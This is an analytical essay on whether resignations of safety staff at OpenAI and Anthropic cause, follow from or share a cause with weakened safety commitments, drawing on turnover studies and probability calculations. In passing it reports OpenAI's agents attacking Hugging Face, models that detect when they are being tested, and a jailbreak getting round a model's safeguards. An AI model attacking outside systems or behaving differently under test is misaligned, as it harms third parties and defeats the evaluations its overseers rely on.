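Altman and Brockman replied to Leike by describing an approach to safety that gave more weight to testing models under development and less to theoretical work for future ones. OpenAI said it had moved the researchers into its wider research organisation to avoid isolating them. Holmes saw some merit in this change in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*. If the executives already preferred this arrangement, the resignations removed two people who could have resisted it.

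The most likely sequence, on the available evidence, combines both explanations. OpenAI did not provide the compute, at least one leader left partly for that reason, and the company then found it easier to end the team.

### Hitzig and Kalinowski

Two resignations in early 2026 are easier to interpret because each person named a recent decision. Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, resigned in a *New York Times* essay on 11 February over the company's decision to introduce advertising in ChatGPT. OpenAI had promised to label the advertisements and keep them from influencing the chatbot's answers. According to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*, Hitzig doubted that the promise would last, because advertising gave the company "strong incentives to override its own rules". She was objecting to a decision OpenAI had already made and also predicting that it would later weaken a commitment.

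Caitlin Kalinowski left OpenAI in March over its agreement to put its models on a classified Pentagon network. OpenAI had reached the agreement soon after Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon collapsed over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Kalinowski wrote that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal weapons acting without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got". Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about surveillance and autonomous weapons*, also quotes OpenAI's reply that the agreement ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Altman conceded that the deal had looked "opportunistic", and the company clarified its restrictions.

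In both cases the decision clearly came first, and the person who left gave it as the reason. Both are good examples of protest, but neither concerned a clause in OpenAI's safety framework. Kalinowski ran robotics and hardware operations, so she was not safety staff. The cases show that employees of an AI developer will resign over a decision they think is wrong, but not that safety staff usually leave because a framework has weakened.

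### Company directors who leave before trouble

A few resignations at one company are a small sample, but finance researchers can study thousands of departures because listed companies have to report who sits on their boards. In their 2015 working paper *Do independent director departures predict future bad events?*, published as a journal article in 2017, Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz examined 7,154 departures of independent directors from 2,282 companies between 1999 and 2010.

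The researchers first estimated how likely each director was to leave, based on factors such as age, other jobs, attendance and the company's recent performance. They counted a departure as a surprise if the director had more than a 75% chance of staying another year but left anyway. About 30% of departures qualified. They then looked for four kinds of bad event over the next 12 months: a correction to the accounts because of irregularities, a class-action suit alleging fraud, an acquisition that investors disliked, and an extreme fall in the share price.

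Across the whole sample, the chance of at least one such event in a year was 18.8%. It was 3.1 to 3.3 percentage points higher after a surprise departure, but there was no such increase after expected departures.

This finding fits both explanations. Directors might leave because they foresee trouble, or trouble might follow because the board has lost a good monitor. To separate the two, the researchers studied the deaths of 124 directors, much as Nguyen and Nielsen did. If losing a director causes trouble, trouble should also follow deaths. They found no statistically significant rise in bad events overall after deaths, and no significant decline in operating performance. They concluded that directors more likely leave because they foresee trouble.

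That conclusion is less secure because 124 deaths is a small number for such a test. When the researchers used only sudden deaths, they estimated that losing a director raised the chance of a bad event by 3.6 percentage points. This is about as large as the original association, but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. They also found some evidence that losing a director caused extreme falls in share price. The estimates for lawsuits and corrected accounts do support their conclusion, since they were small and in the opposite direction.

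Nguyen and Nielsen found that share prices fall on average when independent directors die suddenly, which may seem to contradict this. Fahlenbrach and colleagues point out that the median change was close to zero, and that the average fall came from directors who were especially important to their boards. Losing a director may therefore do little damage unless that director was a key one. This would fit the claim that Superalignment's access to compute at OpenAI depended heavily on Sutskever.

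On balance, the study supports the order of events in the protest explanation, in which trouble at the company leads people to leave. It does not show that the directors left in protest. The researchers think they wanted to protect their reputations or avoid extra work. In a smaller sample with clear announcement dates, only two of the directors who left unexpectedly cited a disagreement with management. Hitzig's reasoning was similar in that she left partly because of what she expected her company to do next, but she gave her reasons publicly.

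### Civil servants under a new president

The order of events is much clearer when a government changes. Civil servants' plans to resign don't decide who wins a presidential election, so if more officials leave after a new president brings in new policies, the change of president is probably the cause.

Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016), in *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the U.S. Federal Government*, used the personnel records of about 3.5 million federal employees from 1988 to 2011. The study, published as a journal article in 2021, excluded political appointees, who are expected to leave, and most of the defence department. The researchers used expert ratings to classify agencies as liberal, moderate or conservative, and counted an agency as mismatched if it was liberal under a Republican president or conservative under a Democrat. They controlled for factors including age,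 occupation, length of service and local unemployment.

The effect was concentrated among about 7,000 career senior executives, who work most closely with the new political leadership. About 7.7% of them left in an ordinary year and 9.3% in a president's first year, which is roughly 110 additional people. Mismatch mattered most in the first three years of an administration. Bolton and colleagues estimated how many senior executives would leave over three years as conditions became less favourable to them:

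| Conditions over three years | Estimated share leaving |
|---|---|
| No new president, no mismatch, agency a high presidential priority | 19.75% |
| The same, with a new president | 21.16% |
| New president and a mismatched agency | 23.98% |
| New president, a mismatched agency and a low presidential priority | 25.85% |

Lower-ranking staff reacted much less. The departure rate among upper-middle grades fell by 0.4 percentage points in a president's first year, perhaps because people stayed to compete for the jobs their superiors had left.

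These results support a modest version of the protest explanation, in which some senior people leave after a change of direction they did not choose, but the records cannot show why each person left. Bolton and colleagues expected officials to leave both because they disliked the new policies and because new leaders shut them out of decisions. Leike's complaint had the same two parts, since he disagreed with OpenAI's priorities and could not get resources for his team.

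Spenkuch, Teso and Xu's *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* found no such pattern in the civil service. The study matched federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 to voter registrations to compare individual officials' politics with the president's. Turnover among political appointees strongly followed the president's party, but turnover in the civil service did not, and many officials served under leaders whose politics they did not share. An effect limited to a few thousand senior executives could disappear in an average over the whole civil service, so the two studies may be compatible. Both suggest that most people who disagree with a new leadership stay.

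### Colleagues who stayed and jobs elsewhere

The main objection to the protest explanation at AI companies is also that most people stay. Everyone on the Superalignment team had the same shortage of compute, and about 25 of them were still there after Leike and Sutskever left. If the broken promise was bad enough to make Leike resign, it is fair to ask why the others did not resign too.

Staff who stay do not necessarily agree with the decision. Some of Kahn's sources asked for anonymity because they feared losing their jobs, so at least a few people who confirmed Leike's complaint had probably not resigned over it. Leaving could also be expensive, because OpenAI's exit terms at the time threatened to take back equity that departing staff had already earned if they criticised the company. Even among senior officials in the least favourable conditions that Bolton and colleagues considered,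 about three-quarters would still be in government after three years. If the protest explanation predicted mass resignations, it would be wrong about nearly every organisation.

Still, the objection limits what a resignation can show. Some of Leike's colleagues may have known the same facts and thought the company's choices reasonable. A weakened commitment is not enough by itself to make someone leave, and the people who leave probably have stronger views, more seniority or better alternatives than those who stay.

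A second objection is that several of the people who left OpenAI had attractive jobs to go to. Leike and Schulman both went to Anthropic, and they might have moved anyway. Bolton and colleagues found that a five-point difference in local unemployment changed senior executives' annual departure rate by about 1.5 percentage points, almost the same as the effect of a president's first year. Opportunities elsewhere may therefore matter about as much as discontent at work. AI researchers have unusually good prospects, so a fairly small grievance might lead one to leave.

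A good job offer may therefore explain why Leike left in May 2024 while less employable colleagues stayed, but not why his team was short of compute in the months before.

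## The view that a common cause drives both

On the common-cause view, most of the overlap between departures and weaker commitments occurs because the same events lead to both. ChatGPT's success after November 2022, for example, made computing power scarce inside OpenAI, because the products needed it, and brought AI researchers more offers from rivals. A safety team could therefore lose its computing power and its leaders in the same year without either loss causing the other.

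### How pressure alone can link the two events

Suppose an analyst records 200 quarters across several AI developers. In half of them, the developer is under high pressure, perhaps because a rival has just released a better model. In each high-pressure quarter, there is a 60% chance that a senior safety staff member leaves and an independent 60% chance that the developer weakens a commitment. In low-pressure quarters, both chances are 10%. Neither event affects the other.

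| Quarters | With a departure | Of these, commitment weakened | Without a departure | Of these, commitment weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High pressure (100) | 60 | 36 (60%) | 40 | 24 (60%) |
| Low pressure (100) | 10 | 1 (10%) | 90 | 9 (10%) |
| All (200) | 70 | 37 (53%) | 130 | 33 (25%) |

At either level of pressure, a departure does not change the chance of a weakening. When the analyst pools all 200 quarters, weakenings are about twice as common in quarters with a departure, because 60 of the 70 quarters with a departure were high-pressure, compared with 40 of the 130 without. If the developers had persuaded everyone to stay, they would have weakened just as many commitments.

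Statisticians call a third factor of this kind a confounder. Analysts usually control for it by comparing quarters with similar pressure, but that requires measuring pressure independently of the departures and the weakened commitments. An analyst who calls a quarter high-pressure because a commitment weakened in it has already assumed that pressure weakened the commitment. There is no agreed measure of pressure on AI developers, so anyone who proposes a common cause should at least say when it occurred and what would count as evidence against their explanation.

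### OpenAI's commercial turn

OpenAI began as a non-profit, and a non-profit board still controlled its business in 2023. On 17 November that year the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire him and any colleagues who followed, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Many had money at stake because the crisis put in doubt a planned sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. Within five days the board agreed to take Altman back, and all but one of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

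This could have affected both staff and policy. It removed directors who might have held management to its promises, and safety staff learned from it that the board could not sustain a decision that investors and most employees opposed. Kokotajlo said the company changed decisively at that point, and most of Kahn's sources said the compute shortage was worst in the months that followed.

The timing of OpenAI's safety framework fits less well with the idea that the crisis turned the company's leaders against safety commitments. OpenAI published the first version in December 2023, within a month of Altman's return. Work on it had probably started before the crisis, because the company had announced the Preparedness team in October, but the leaders could still have shelved it.

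Investors then added their own conditions. When OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024, the terms reportedly let investors turn their stakes into debt if OpenAI did not change its corporate structure within two years. The following spring, the Japanese investor SoftBank agreed to invest a much larger sum, which would shrink if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of 2025. In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit, and removed the old caps on investors' returns. The non-profit kept control and about a quarter of the shares.

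A company with billions of dollars depending on a deadline has a reason to avoid promises that could delay a product. However, the restructuring also produced a safeguard, because the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have challenged the plan, required oversight by Zico Kolter's safety committee.

The "commercial turn" could date from Microsoft's first investment in 2019, from November 2023, from the funding terms of 2024 or from the completed restructuring, so the phrase can fit almost any sequence of events. Most of OpenAI's safety departures came after at least two of those. Testing the explanation requires choosing one of these dates. If the investors' deadlines mattered most, OpenAI should have lost more safety staff and weakened more commitments between October 2024 and October 2025 than in the year before. The April 2025 revision of the framework falls in that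 period. But four of the seven senior people who left or changed posts in the year before the revision (Sutskever, Leike, Mądry and Schulman) had done so before the first deadline existed.

### Competition between developers

The evidence for competition is more direct, because companies have cited it in their own policies. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable protection. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to halt development, arguing that less cautious rivals would dominate if it paused alone, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that the two companies are competing steeply with each other and trying to stay ahead of Chinese developers. This rivalry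 also gives safety staff more employers to choose from and less time to do their work.

These stated reasons deserve some suspicion, since a company can more easily say that rivals left it no choice than admit it wanted the revenue. The political communication scholar Dave Karpf accepted that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals at the time. A company in the lead should have more room to keep a costly promise than one that has fallen behind.

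If competition leads companies to weaken their safety commitments, they should do so soon after a rival overtakes them and mostly keep the commitments while they are ahead. Outsiders could check this against models' release dates and independent test scores, although a company may know about a rival's next model before the public does.

An explanation based on competition must also account for the commitments that got stricter while the race continued. *Google Strengthens Its Safety Framework* covers a tightening in September 2025, the month OpenAI announced an investment of up to $100 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI stopped training its latest models for two weeks in August 2026 and resumed under tighter controls. OpenAI did so after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so a serious incident can evidently outweigh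 competition for a time. Competition can account for commitments weakening in some months and tightening in others only if its intensity changed, and the people who cite it rarely say when it did.

### Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Of the people who left, Jacob Coxon stated the common-cause explanation most clearly. He resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast quantities of data. Because he was not safety staff, his departure can't be an example of erosion in the usual sense.

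In his resignation thread, Coxon said he thought many people at OpenAI had not really taken in what was at stake. People at Anthropic had, he said, but they were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. If he is right, understanding the danger does not free a company from competitive pressure, and may even give it a reason to go faster.

In a *Wall Street Journal* interview that To Vima republished, he said he had left OpenAI for Anthropic because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, and had found its efforts earnest. But he had concluded that no company could responsibly build AI that outperforms people across a range of tasks unless governments stepped in or the whole industry slowed down together. He thought safety trade-offs were inevitable while companies were competing.

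In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he worried about what would come next, saying, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." His account is first-hand evidence that the race can make someone leave, but only a prediction that it will weaken commitments at Anthropic. He had been there for just four months, in a job where he would have learned more about how the company trained models than about how it set its policies.

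Anthropic dropped the pledge from its policy in February, before he joined. He knew, or could have known, about the change when he took the job, so it probably did not cause him to leave, and his later resignation did not cause the change. But the company cited competition as its reason for dropping the pledge, and he cited competition as his reason for leaving. This is close to what a pure common cause would look like. However, the two events were about seven months apart, while the disputed cases usually involve gaps of days or weeks.

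Amodei replied within days. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on 12 September, he wrote that commercial incentives could spur a race to the bottom and that companies must slow how fast they improve their models. PBS News covered the essay the same day in *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026). The next day, Amodei told CBS News, "We need to slow down" (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026). The software blogger paddo reports in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) that Amodei also told CNN he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

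Coxon and Amodei differed over the remedy. Coxon said that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving what models can do. Amodei said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Under his plan, Anthropic would act alone to give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. To limit the rate of progress, companies in democratic countries would coordinate, and then there would be an attempt to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. He said some of the coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support.

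A departing researcher and the chief executive he left behind blame the same race, which is some evidence for this view. But the explanation suits them both, because it lets someone who leaves criticise a company without accusing former colleagues of bad faith, and it lets an executive present the company's decisions as forced by circumstances. Nearly 1,400 employees of AI companies signed a letter in July asking the US government to help slow the technology down, according to a CNN story carried by Egypt Independent. Far fewer have publicly resigned over the same worry. Even if the race is the underlying cause, something else must determine who leaves.

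### Preparing to sell shares to the public

Anthropic and OpenAI both spent part of 2026 preparing to list on the stock market. In September, Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $2 trillion, according to To Vima. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discussed the company's listing document on 27 October, by which time Anthropic had filed it with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Anthropic listed in November.

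A stock market listing gives a company reason to reconsider its promises. New shareholders expect growth, which a pledge to stop development under certain conditions puts at risk. A broken public promise could also give shareholders grounds to sue, so cautious lawyers may prefer looser wording. Anthropic was at least open about the dangers in its listing document. Fortune reported that the risk factors included the end of humanity, a feud with the Pentagon and Amodei's reputation.

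The effect on staff is more complicated, because shares give them a reason to wait. Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested (become his to keep). Others who shared his worries may have decided to stay until they could sell. If listings matter, departures should become less common in the months before a listing and more common once employees can sell, whatever happens to safety policy in the meantime. A group of safety staff leaving Anthropic in 2027 could therefore be a poor sign of what the company was doing that year.

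Listing cannot explain the earlier events at OpenAI, since the compute shortage, the 2024 departures and the April 2025 revision all came well before the 2026 preparations. The preparations also did not push Anthropic only toward weaker commitments. It promised in September to admit the outside evaluators, and it paused the general release of new advanced models in November, the month it listed. Investors may have liked these steps, since the company had stressed responsible development when it approached them.

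Its lobbying in the same weeks was less clearly cautious. A draft bill leaked from the company would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz doubted it was better than no bill, although he thought it was stronger in some ways than the proposal it was based on. If preparation for a listing can explain both the promises and the bill, it does not predict much. A more precise claim would be that listing encourages commitments investors can see and discourages ones that could stop a product. Anthropic's release pause is at least one piece of evidence against even that claim.

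### The political climate

The United States has no federal law regulating AI models. The Trump administration has preferred light regulation and, as Huamani noted, has been keen to win the race with China. Companies therefore face little penalty from Washington for dropping a voluntary promise, and safety staff may think a law is less likely to make up for what their employer won't do.

Political pressure has not affected every company in the same way. In late February 2026, the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, which restricts military contractors from doing business with it. Within hours, Amodei answered questions about why the company would not give the government its AI without restrictions, as recorded in CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. Only days before, Anthropic had cited its rivals when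 it removed its pledge to halt development. It then kept its limits on military use at considerable cost, so general pressure cannot explain both decisions. OpenAI accepted a Pentagon contract soon afterwards, and Kalinowski resigned over it.

The government has sometimes been more cautious than the company. *AI #173* describes how the White House used export controls in June to shut down Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 models. Officials cited a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) and complained that Amodei had not taken it seriously enough. He had tried to explain why he saw no need to turn the model off.

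If the change of administration in January 2025 was an important cause, American developers in general should have weakened their safety commitments and lost safety staff more often after it. The main OpenAI cases do not support this. OpenAI fell short on its compute promise and lost Leike, Sutskever, Schulman and Brundage while Joe Biden was president, and his administration had ordered developers to report the results of their safety tests. Politics may still have made it easier for developers to weaken commitments later, as OpenAI did in its revision three months after Biden left office.

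### Faster progress in AI itself

A promise to stop when a model becomes dangerous requires no sacrifice while models are far from dangerous, but it can mean months of delay as they approach the threshold. Promised tests also become a greater burden when a company releases models more often, which was one of OpenAI's reasons for moving to automated testing in 2025. Rapid progress can therefore weaken commitments even if executives' goals stay the same.

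The same progress can frighten staff. Coxon told Axios that models that can detect when they are being tested had become "just a daily fact" of the work. He said this kind of change, combined with the pressure to win, was his breaking point. Amodei wrote that AI had advanced drastically faster since about summer 2026, mainly because AI had become better at building its successors.

If this is the common cause, companies should loosen the clauses their models are about to trigger and leave alone those that concern remote dangers. OpenAI's 2025 revision only partly fits this prediction. As predicted, it raised the threshold for biological weapons when the company expected its models to become capable of real harm soon. But it also stopped treating nuclear risks as a trigger for the full safeguards, although that clause was unlikely to delay a release. It also made the most severe threshold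 for cyberattacks easier to reach, which is the opposite of the prediction.

Faster progress can also lead to stricter proposals. In June 2026 Amodei argued that the government should require tests for cyber, biological and other severe risks because "AI is advancing at a lightning pace" (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). In his September essay, he argued that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks, but had since become worthwhile. Capability gains probably make companies revisit their commitments more often, but whether the new versions are weaker seems to depend on who is revising them and what else those people want.

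### When pressure is only the first step

Pressures such as an investor's deadline or a rival's release affect a safety commitment only when an executive responds to them, and they affect staffing only when someone decides to leave. So a common cause is often the first step in one of the other explanations.

In Amodei's account of OpenAI's lost charter clause, for example, the pressure came from a deal with Microsoft. If losing the clause contributed to his leaving, his departure is still a case of protest. Competition could just as easily start a case of erosion. A rival might hire a company's best safety researcher, leaving nobody who knows why a particular test matters, and the company might then drop the test when it next revises its safety commitments.

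A common cause is a distinct explanation only if neither of its effects influences the other. The researcher leaves for a better offer without knowing or caring about the policy, and the executives would have dropped the test even if the researcher had stayed. This is why, in the worked example, developers weakened commitments at the same rate in high-pressure quarters with and without a departure. If erosion or protest were also at work, the two rates would differ. For example, developers might have weakened a commitment in 42 of the 60 high-pressure quarters with a departure (70%) and in 18 of the 40 without one (45%). The total number of weakened commitments in those quarters would still be 60, and pressure would still explain much of the pooled difference, but it would not explain the difference between these two rates.

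Where pressure works by driving safety staff out, persuading them to stay would protect some commitments even while the race continued.

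## What each story predicts, and how much could be coincidence

A single resignation followed by a weakened commitment usually fits all three explanations. An observer can tell them apart only where their predictions differ, and on some points the predictions are nearly the same.

| Evidence | Erosion | Protest | Common cause | Do they really differ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of decision and exit | Exit first | Decision or broken promise first | Either order | Yes, but only on internal dates |
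| Delay between them | Usually months, until the next revision or budget | Days to months, while objections fail | No fixed delay | Barely |
| Who drafts the weaker text | People outside safety, or safety staff who have lost their allies | Anyone, often over the leaver's objections | Anyone, including safety staff who accept that the pressure is real | Partly |
| Companies that keep their safety staff | Commitments mostly hold | Commitments can weaken anyway | Commitments weaken as much as at rivals under the same pressure | Yes, if staff stayed for unrelated reasons |
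| What leavers say | Personal reasons, or fears about what will follow | A particular decision already taken | The race between companies, or a better job | Yes, if they are candid |

The delay between a departure and a weaker commitment gets much of the public attention, but it does the least to distinguish the explanations. A very short delay even counts against erosion, the explanation that departures weaken commitments. If a rewritten policy appears two weeks after someone resigns, the company had almost certainly begun writing it while that person was still there. A departure can do damage that quickly only if the damage requires no drafting, for instance if managers stop approving a team's requests for computing power.

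Evidence about who wrote the weaker text is useful mainly when it points to safety staff, as it did for OpenAI's April 2025 revision. If people outside safety wrote it, all three explanations are still possible.

The erosion and protest explanations both predict firmer commitments at companies that lose few safety staff, since under the protest explanation those staff had less to object to. A simple comparison between companies therefore does little to separate the two. The comparison is more informative when people stayed for reasons unrelated to policy, such as shares they would lose by leaving. If erosion is right, commitments at a company where this happened should hold up better than at a rival under similar pressure. Under the other two explanations, keeping those people should make little difference.

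### Why the order of events can mislead

Even complete internal dates would not always show whether a departure led to a weaker commitment or followed from it, because people can leave before a decision they expect. Suppose executives circulate a draft in January that drops a promised test. A researcher who opposes the change expects to lose the argument and resigns in February. The board approves the draft in March, and the company publishes it in May. The resignation came before both the decision and the announcement, as erosion predicts, even though the draft caused the resignation.

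This anticipation is probably common. Hitzig, Coxon and many of the company directors in Fahlenbrach and colleagues' study seem to have left partly because of what they expected to happen.

The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose the researcher tells a manager in January that they will leave in April, when some of their shares vest. The manager stops inviting them to policy meetings, and in February the company drops the test. The decision comes before the exit, as it would if the researcher had left in protest, but the company found the test easier to drop because the person who defended it was leaving. Sutskever was in a more extreme version of this position because he was absent for his last six months at OpenAI.

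Slow announcements make the public order of events even less reliable, so it would be more useful to know what the departure changed. If the clause read the same in drafts from before and after the company learned that the clause's defender was leaving, erosion probably did not weaken it. If the clause survived several drafts and then disappeared after the company learned of the departure, erosion becomes much more likely.

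### How a feedback loop would differ from a single cause

A feedback loop combines protest and erosion. Each weakening drives people out, and their absence makes further weakening easier. Suppose each weakening causes *a* departures on average, and each departure causes *b* further weakenings. One weakening then leads to an average of *a* × *b* more. If *a* is 2 and *b* is 0.25, the product is 0.5, so an initial weakening leads on average to half of another, then a quarter, and so on. The average total is two weakenings, including the first, and four departures. If the product is 1 or more, the process tends to continue until the company runs out of safety staff or of commitments to weaken.

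A burst of competition that directly caused two weakenings and four departures would produce the same totals. If competition were the only cause, weakenings and departures should both become rarer once the pressure eases, whereas a loop can continue for a while by itself. In a loop, the later weakenings should also mostly affect the subjects that the people who left used to defend. If the company replaced those people with others of equal standing, *b* would fall and the loop should slow down even under constant pressure.

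People also follow colleagues who leave, so a run of resignations does not by itself show a loop. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) notes that frequent departures can interrupt projects and unsettle other employees. When the Nobel laureate John Jumper left Google DeepMind for Anthropic in June 2026, two researchers who had worked with him on AlphaFold, the company's protein-structure system, soon followed. No policy change is needed to explain this. A loop requires that one set of departures weaken some commitment before the next set begins.

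A loop could also run in the other direction, with kept commitments attracting people who want to keep them and putting pressure on rivals. Amodei says many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He has an obvious motive to believe this, but the mechanism is plausible because companies compete so hard for staff.

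### How often AI researchers change jobs

Ordinary turnover is considerable, and any of these patterns has to stand out against it. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks careers, estimated how many employees the main developers keep. Its figures count how many people hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports more recent figures from Zeki Data, a British firm that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies.

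| Company | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Implied loss per year | Hires per exit (Zeki) | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% | 22 (2025) | 152% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% | 5.7 (2025) | 97% |
| Meta | 64% | 20% | 3 (2025) | not given |

The implied yearly loss assumes that people leave at a steady rate. For OpenAI, keeping 82% in each of two years leaves 67%.

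Zeki's figures can be used for a rough check of SignalFire's exit rates. If Anthropic hires 22 people for each one who leaves, it gains 21 per exit, so growth of 152% a year implies that exits equal about 7% of its staff at the start of the year. The same calculation gives about 21% for OpenAI. Both results are close to SignalFire's, although the data and years differ. Neither firm reports safety staff separately.

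At these rates, a safety group of 30 would lose about three people a year to ordinary turnover at Anthropic and five or six at OpenAI. Kokotajlo's estimate implies that about 14 of OpenAI's roughly 30 safety staff had left by August 2024, while two years of ordinary turnover would account for about ten. This suggests that safety staff were leaving faster than their colleagues, unless his estimate covers more than two years.

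Much of the ordinary turnover comes from outside offers. Zeki found that 25% of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan that the reasons for leaving included cash-heavy offers, low morale, frustration over the company's place in the AI race and the appeal of shares in companies about to go public. OpenAI has paid retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million and let new employees' stock options vest sooner, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, which cites *The Wall Street Journal*.

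Others leave to start companies. In August 2026, Jeff Dean, DeepMind's chief scientist, left with three senior colleagues to found Discovery Loop. David Silver, who led much of DeepMind's work on game-playing AI, had already left to found Ineffable Intelligence, which investors now value at $5.1 billion.

A list of departures can be a poor guide to why people left, as Lilian Weng's career shows. After leaving her post as OpenAI's safety lead, she co-founded the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, which she left in summer 2026. Axios cites a report that she was returning to OpenAI to work on AI that helps improve later AI. Someone who thought OpenAI had abandoned safety probably would not go back for that job, though her opinion may have changed since she left.

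Rapid hiring can also change a company without anyone leaving. In November 2026, the investor Paul Kedrosky estimated that the median employee had been at Anthropic for about nine months, which he attributed to the pace of hiring, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). If he is right, about half the staff arrived after mid-February, around the time version 3.0 of the company's policy took effect, and so had little or no experience of working under the earlier versions. Even with excellent retention, the share of employees who know why an old clause existed could become small.

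### What companies say when safety staff leave

Companies can respond to almost any resignation by saying that people in this industry change jobs all the time. The turnover figures lend that reply some support, and it is often true as a statement about numbers. But a turnover rate counts every departure equally, so a company can have normal turnover and still lose the only person with enough influence to defend a commitment.

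Another common reply is that the company has reorganised the work. OpenAI said this about Superalignment, and again when it spread the Preparedness team's duties across several groups. Outsiders can check part of this claim by asking who is now responsible for the work, whether that person can delay a release, and whether the promised tests still appear in the company's published results. If no one is specifically responsible, the company has weakened a commitment even if everyone on the old team still works there.

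Companies also point to new hires. Anthropic has a strong case on numbers, since 22 people joined for each one who left in 2025. Whether newcomers replace a safety advocate who left depends on their standing in the company and why they joined. A source told Axios that Amodei had expressed concern about people joining for the money instead of the mission.

### The chance of a match at Anthropic

Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, resigned from Anthropic 15 days before version 3.0 of its safety policy took effect in February 2026. The timing looks suspicious but could be a coincidence, since Anthropic revises the policy often enough that some resignations should fall this close to a revision.

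Anthropic published the first version on 19 September 2023 and revised it eight times by 8 July 2026, a period of 1,023 days. The shortest gap between revisions was 27 days, so the 15-day periods before each revision do not overlap. Together they cover 120 days, or about 12% of the total. A departure on a random day therefore has about an 88% chance of falling outside all of them. The chance that five independent departures all fall outside is about 54% (0.883^5), so there is about a 46% chance that at least one falls within the 15 days before a revision.

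With a 90-day window, the chance that at least one of five departures would match a revision by coincidence is 94%. The 90-day periods before revisions overlap, but together they cover 448 days, or 44% of the total. Anyone who left Anthropic between 26 November 2025 and 7 July 2026 did so within 90 days before a revision.

Many of these revisions did not weaken anything important, so it is fairer to repeat the calculation with only those that did. Five loosened at least one clause. Three of these changes are the longer testing interval in version 2.0, the removal of insiders from a security rule in 2.2, and the rewrite in 3.0. In addition, version 2.1 dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before reaching it, and version 3.4 ended the sharing of fully unredacted risk reports with all regular-clearance staff, promising them to at least 200 employees instead.

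Versions 2.2 and 3.0 most clearly weakened the policy, because versions 2.0, 2.1 and 3.4 also added requirements. Version 3.0 added requirements too, but it dropped the pause commitment that GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes in the original policy.

| Revisions counted | Share of days within 15 days before one | Chance of at least one match | Share of days within 90 days before one | Chance of at least one match |
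|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | 12% | 46% | 44% | 94% |
| The five that loosened a clause | 7% | 32% | 39% | 92% |
| Versions 2.2 and 3.0 | 3% | 14% | 18% | 62% |

Anthropic called version 2.2 a minor revision. For version 3.0 alone, the chance of a match within 15 days is about 7%.

Extending the period makes little difference. The count ends with version 3.4, but Anthropic removed a goal from its safety roadmap on 19 October 2026 after completing it early. Counting that as a ninth revision gives a 47% chance of a match within 15 days.

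So a single match with any revision is weak evidence. It would favor even an explanation that guaranteed a match over coincidence by only a factor of about two. A match with version 3.0 in particular is harder to attribute to luck, but the 7% figure overstates how surprising it is. People began discussing a 15-day gap because Sharma's resignation produced one. They would probably also have been suspicious if the gap had been 20 days or a different clause had changed, and they would have noticed a resignation just after a revision and read it as protest. If we count the 15 days after each of the eight revisions as well as the 15 days before, the chance of a match within the same period rises from 46% to about 70%.

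### What the calculation leaves out

The figure of five departures is an assumption and may be too low. If Anthropic had kept a steady safety staff of 30, SignalFire's rate would imply about nine ordinary departures over the period, and the chance of a match within 15 days would be about two in three. The team presumably grew, so this is a rough guide.

Departures are not independent either. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, told Nolan that researchers who set up companies were taking some of their friends with them. If the five leavers had left in two groups, the chance of any match would fall to about 22%, but a match would involve several people and look far more alarming.

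People also do not leave on random days. They may wait for shares to vest or a model launch to finish, and companies may revise their policies around the same launches. Matches would then be more common than the calculation suggests, even if no departure affected a policy. This is a mild form of the common-cause explanation, so ruling out pure coincidence would not show that erosion or protest explains the matches.

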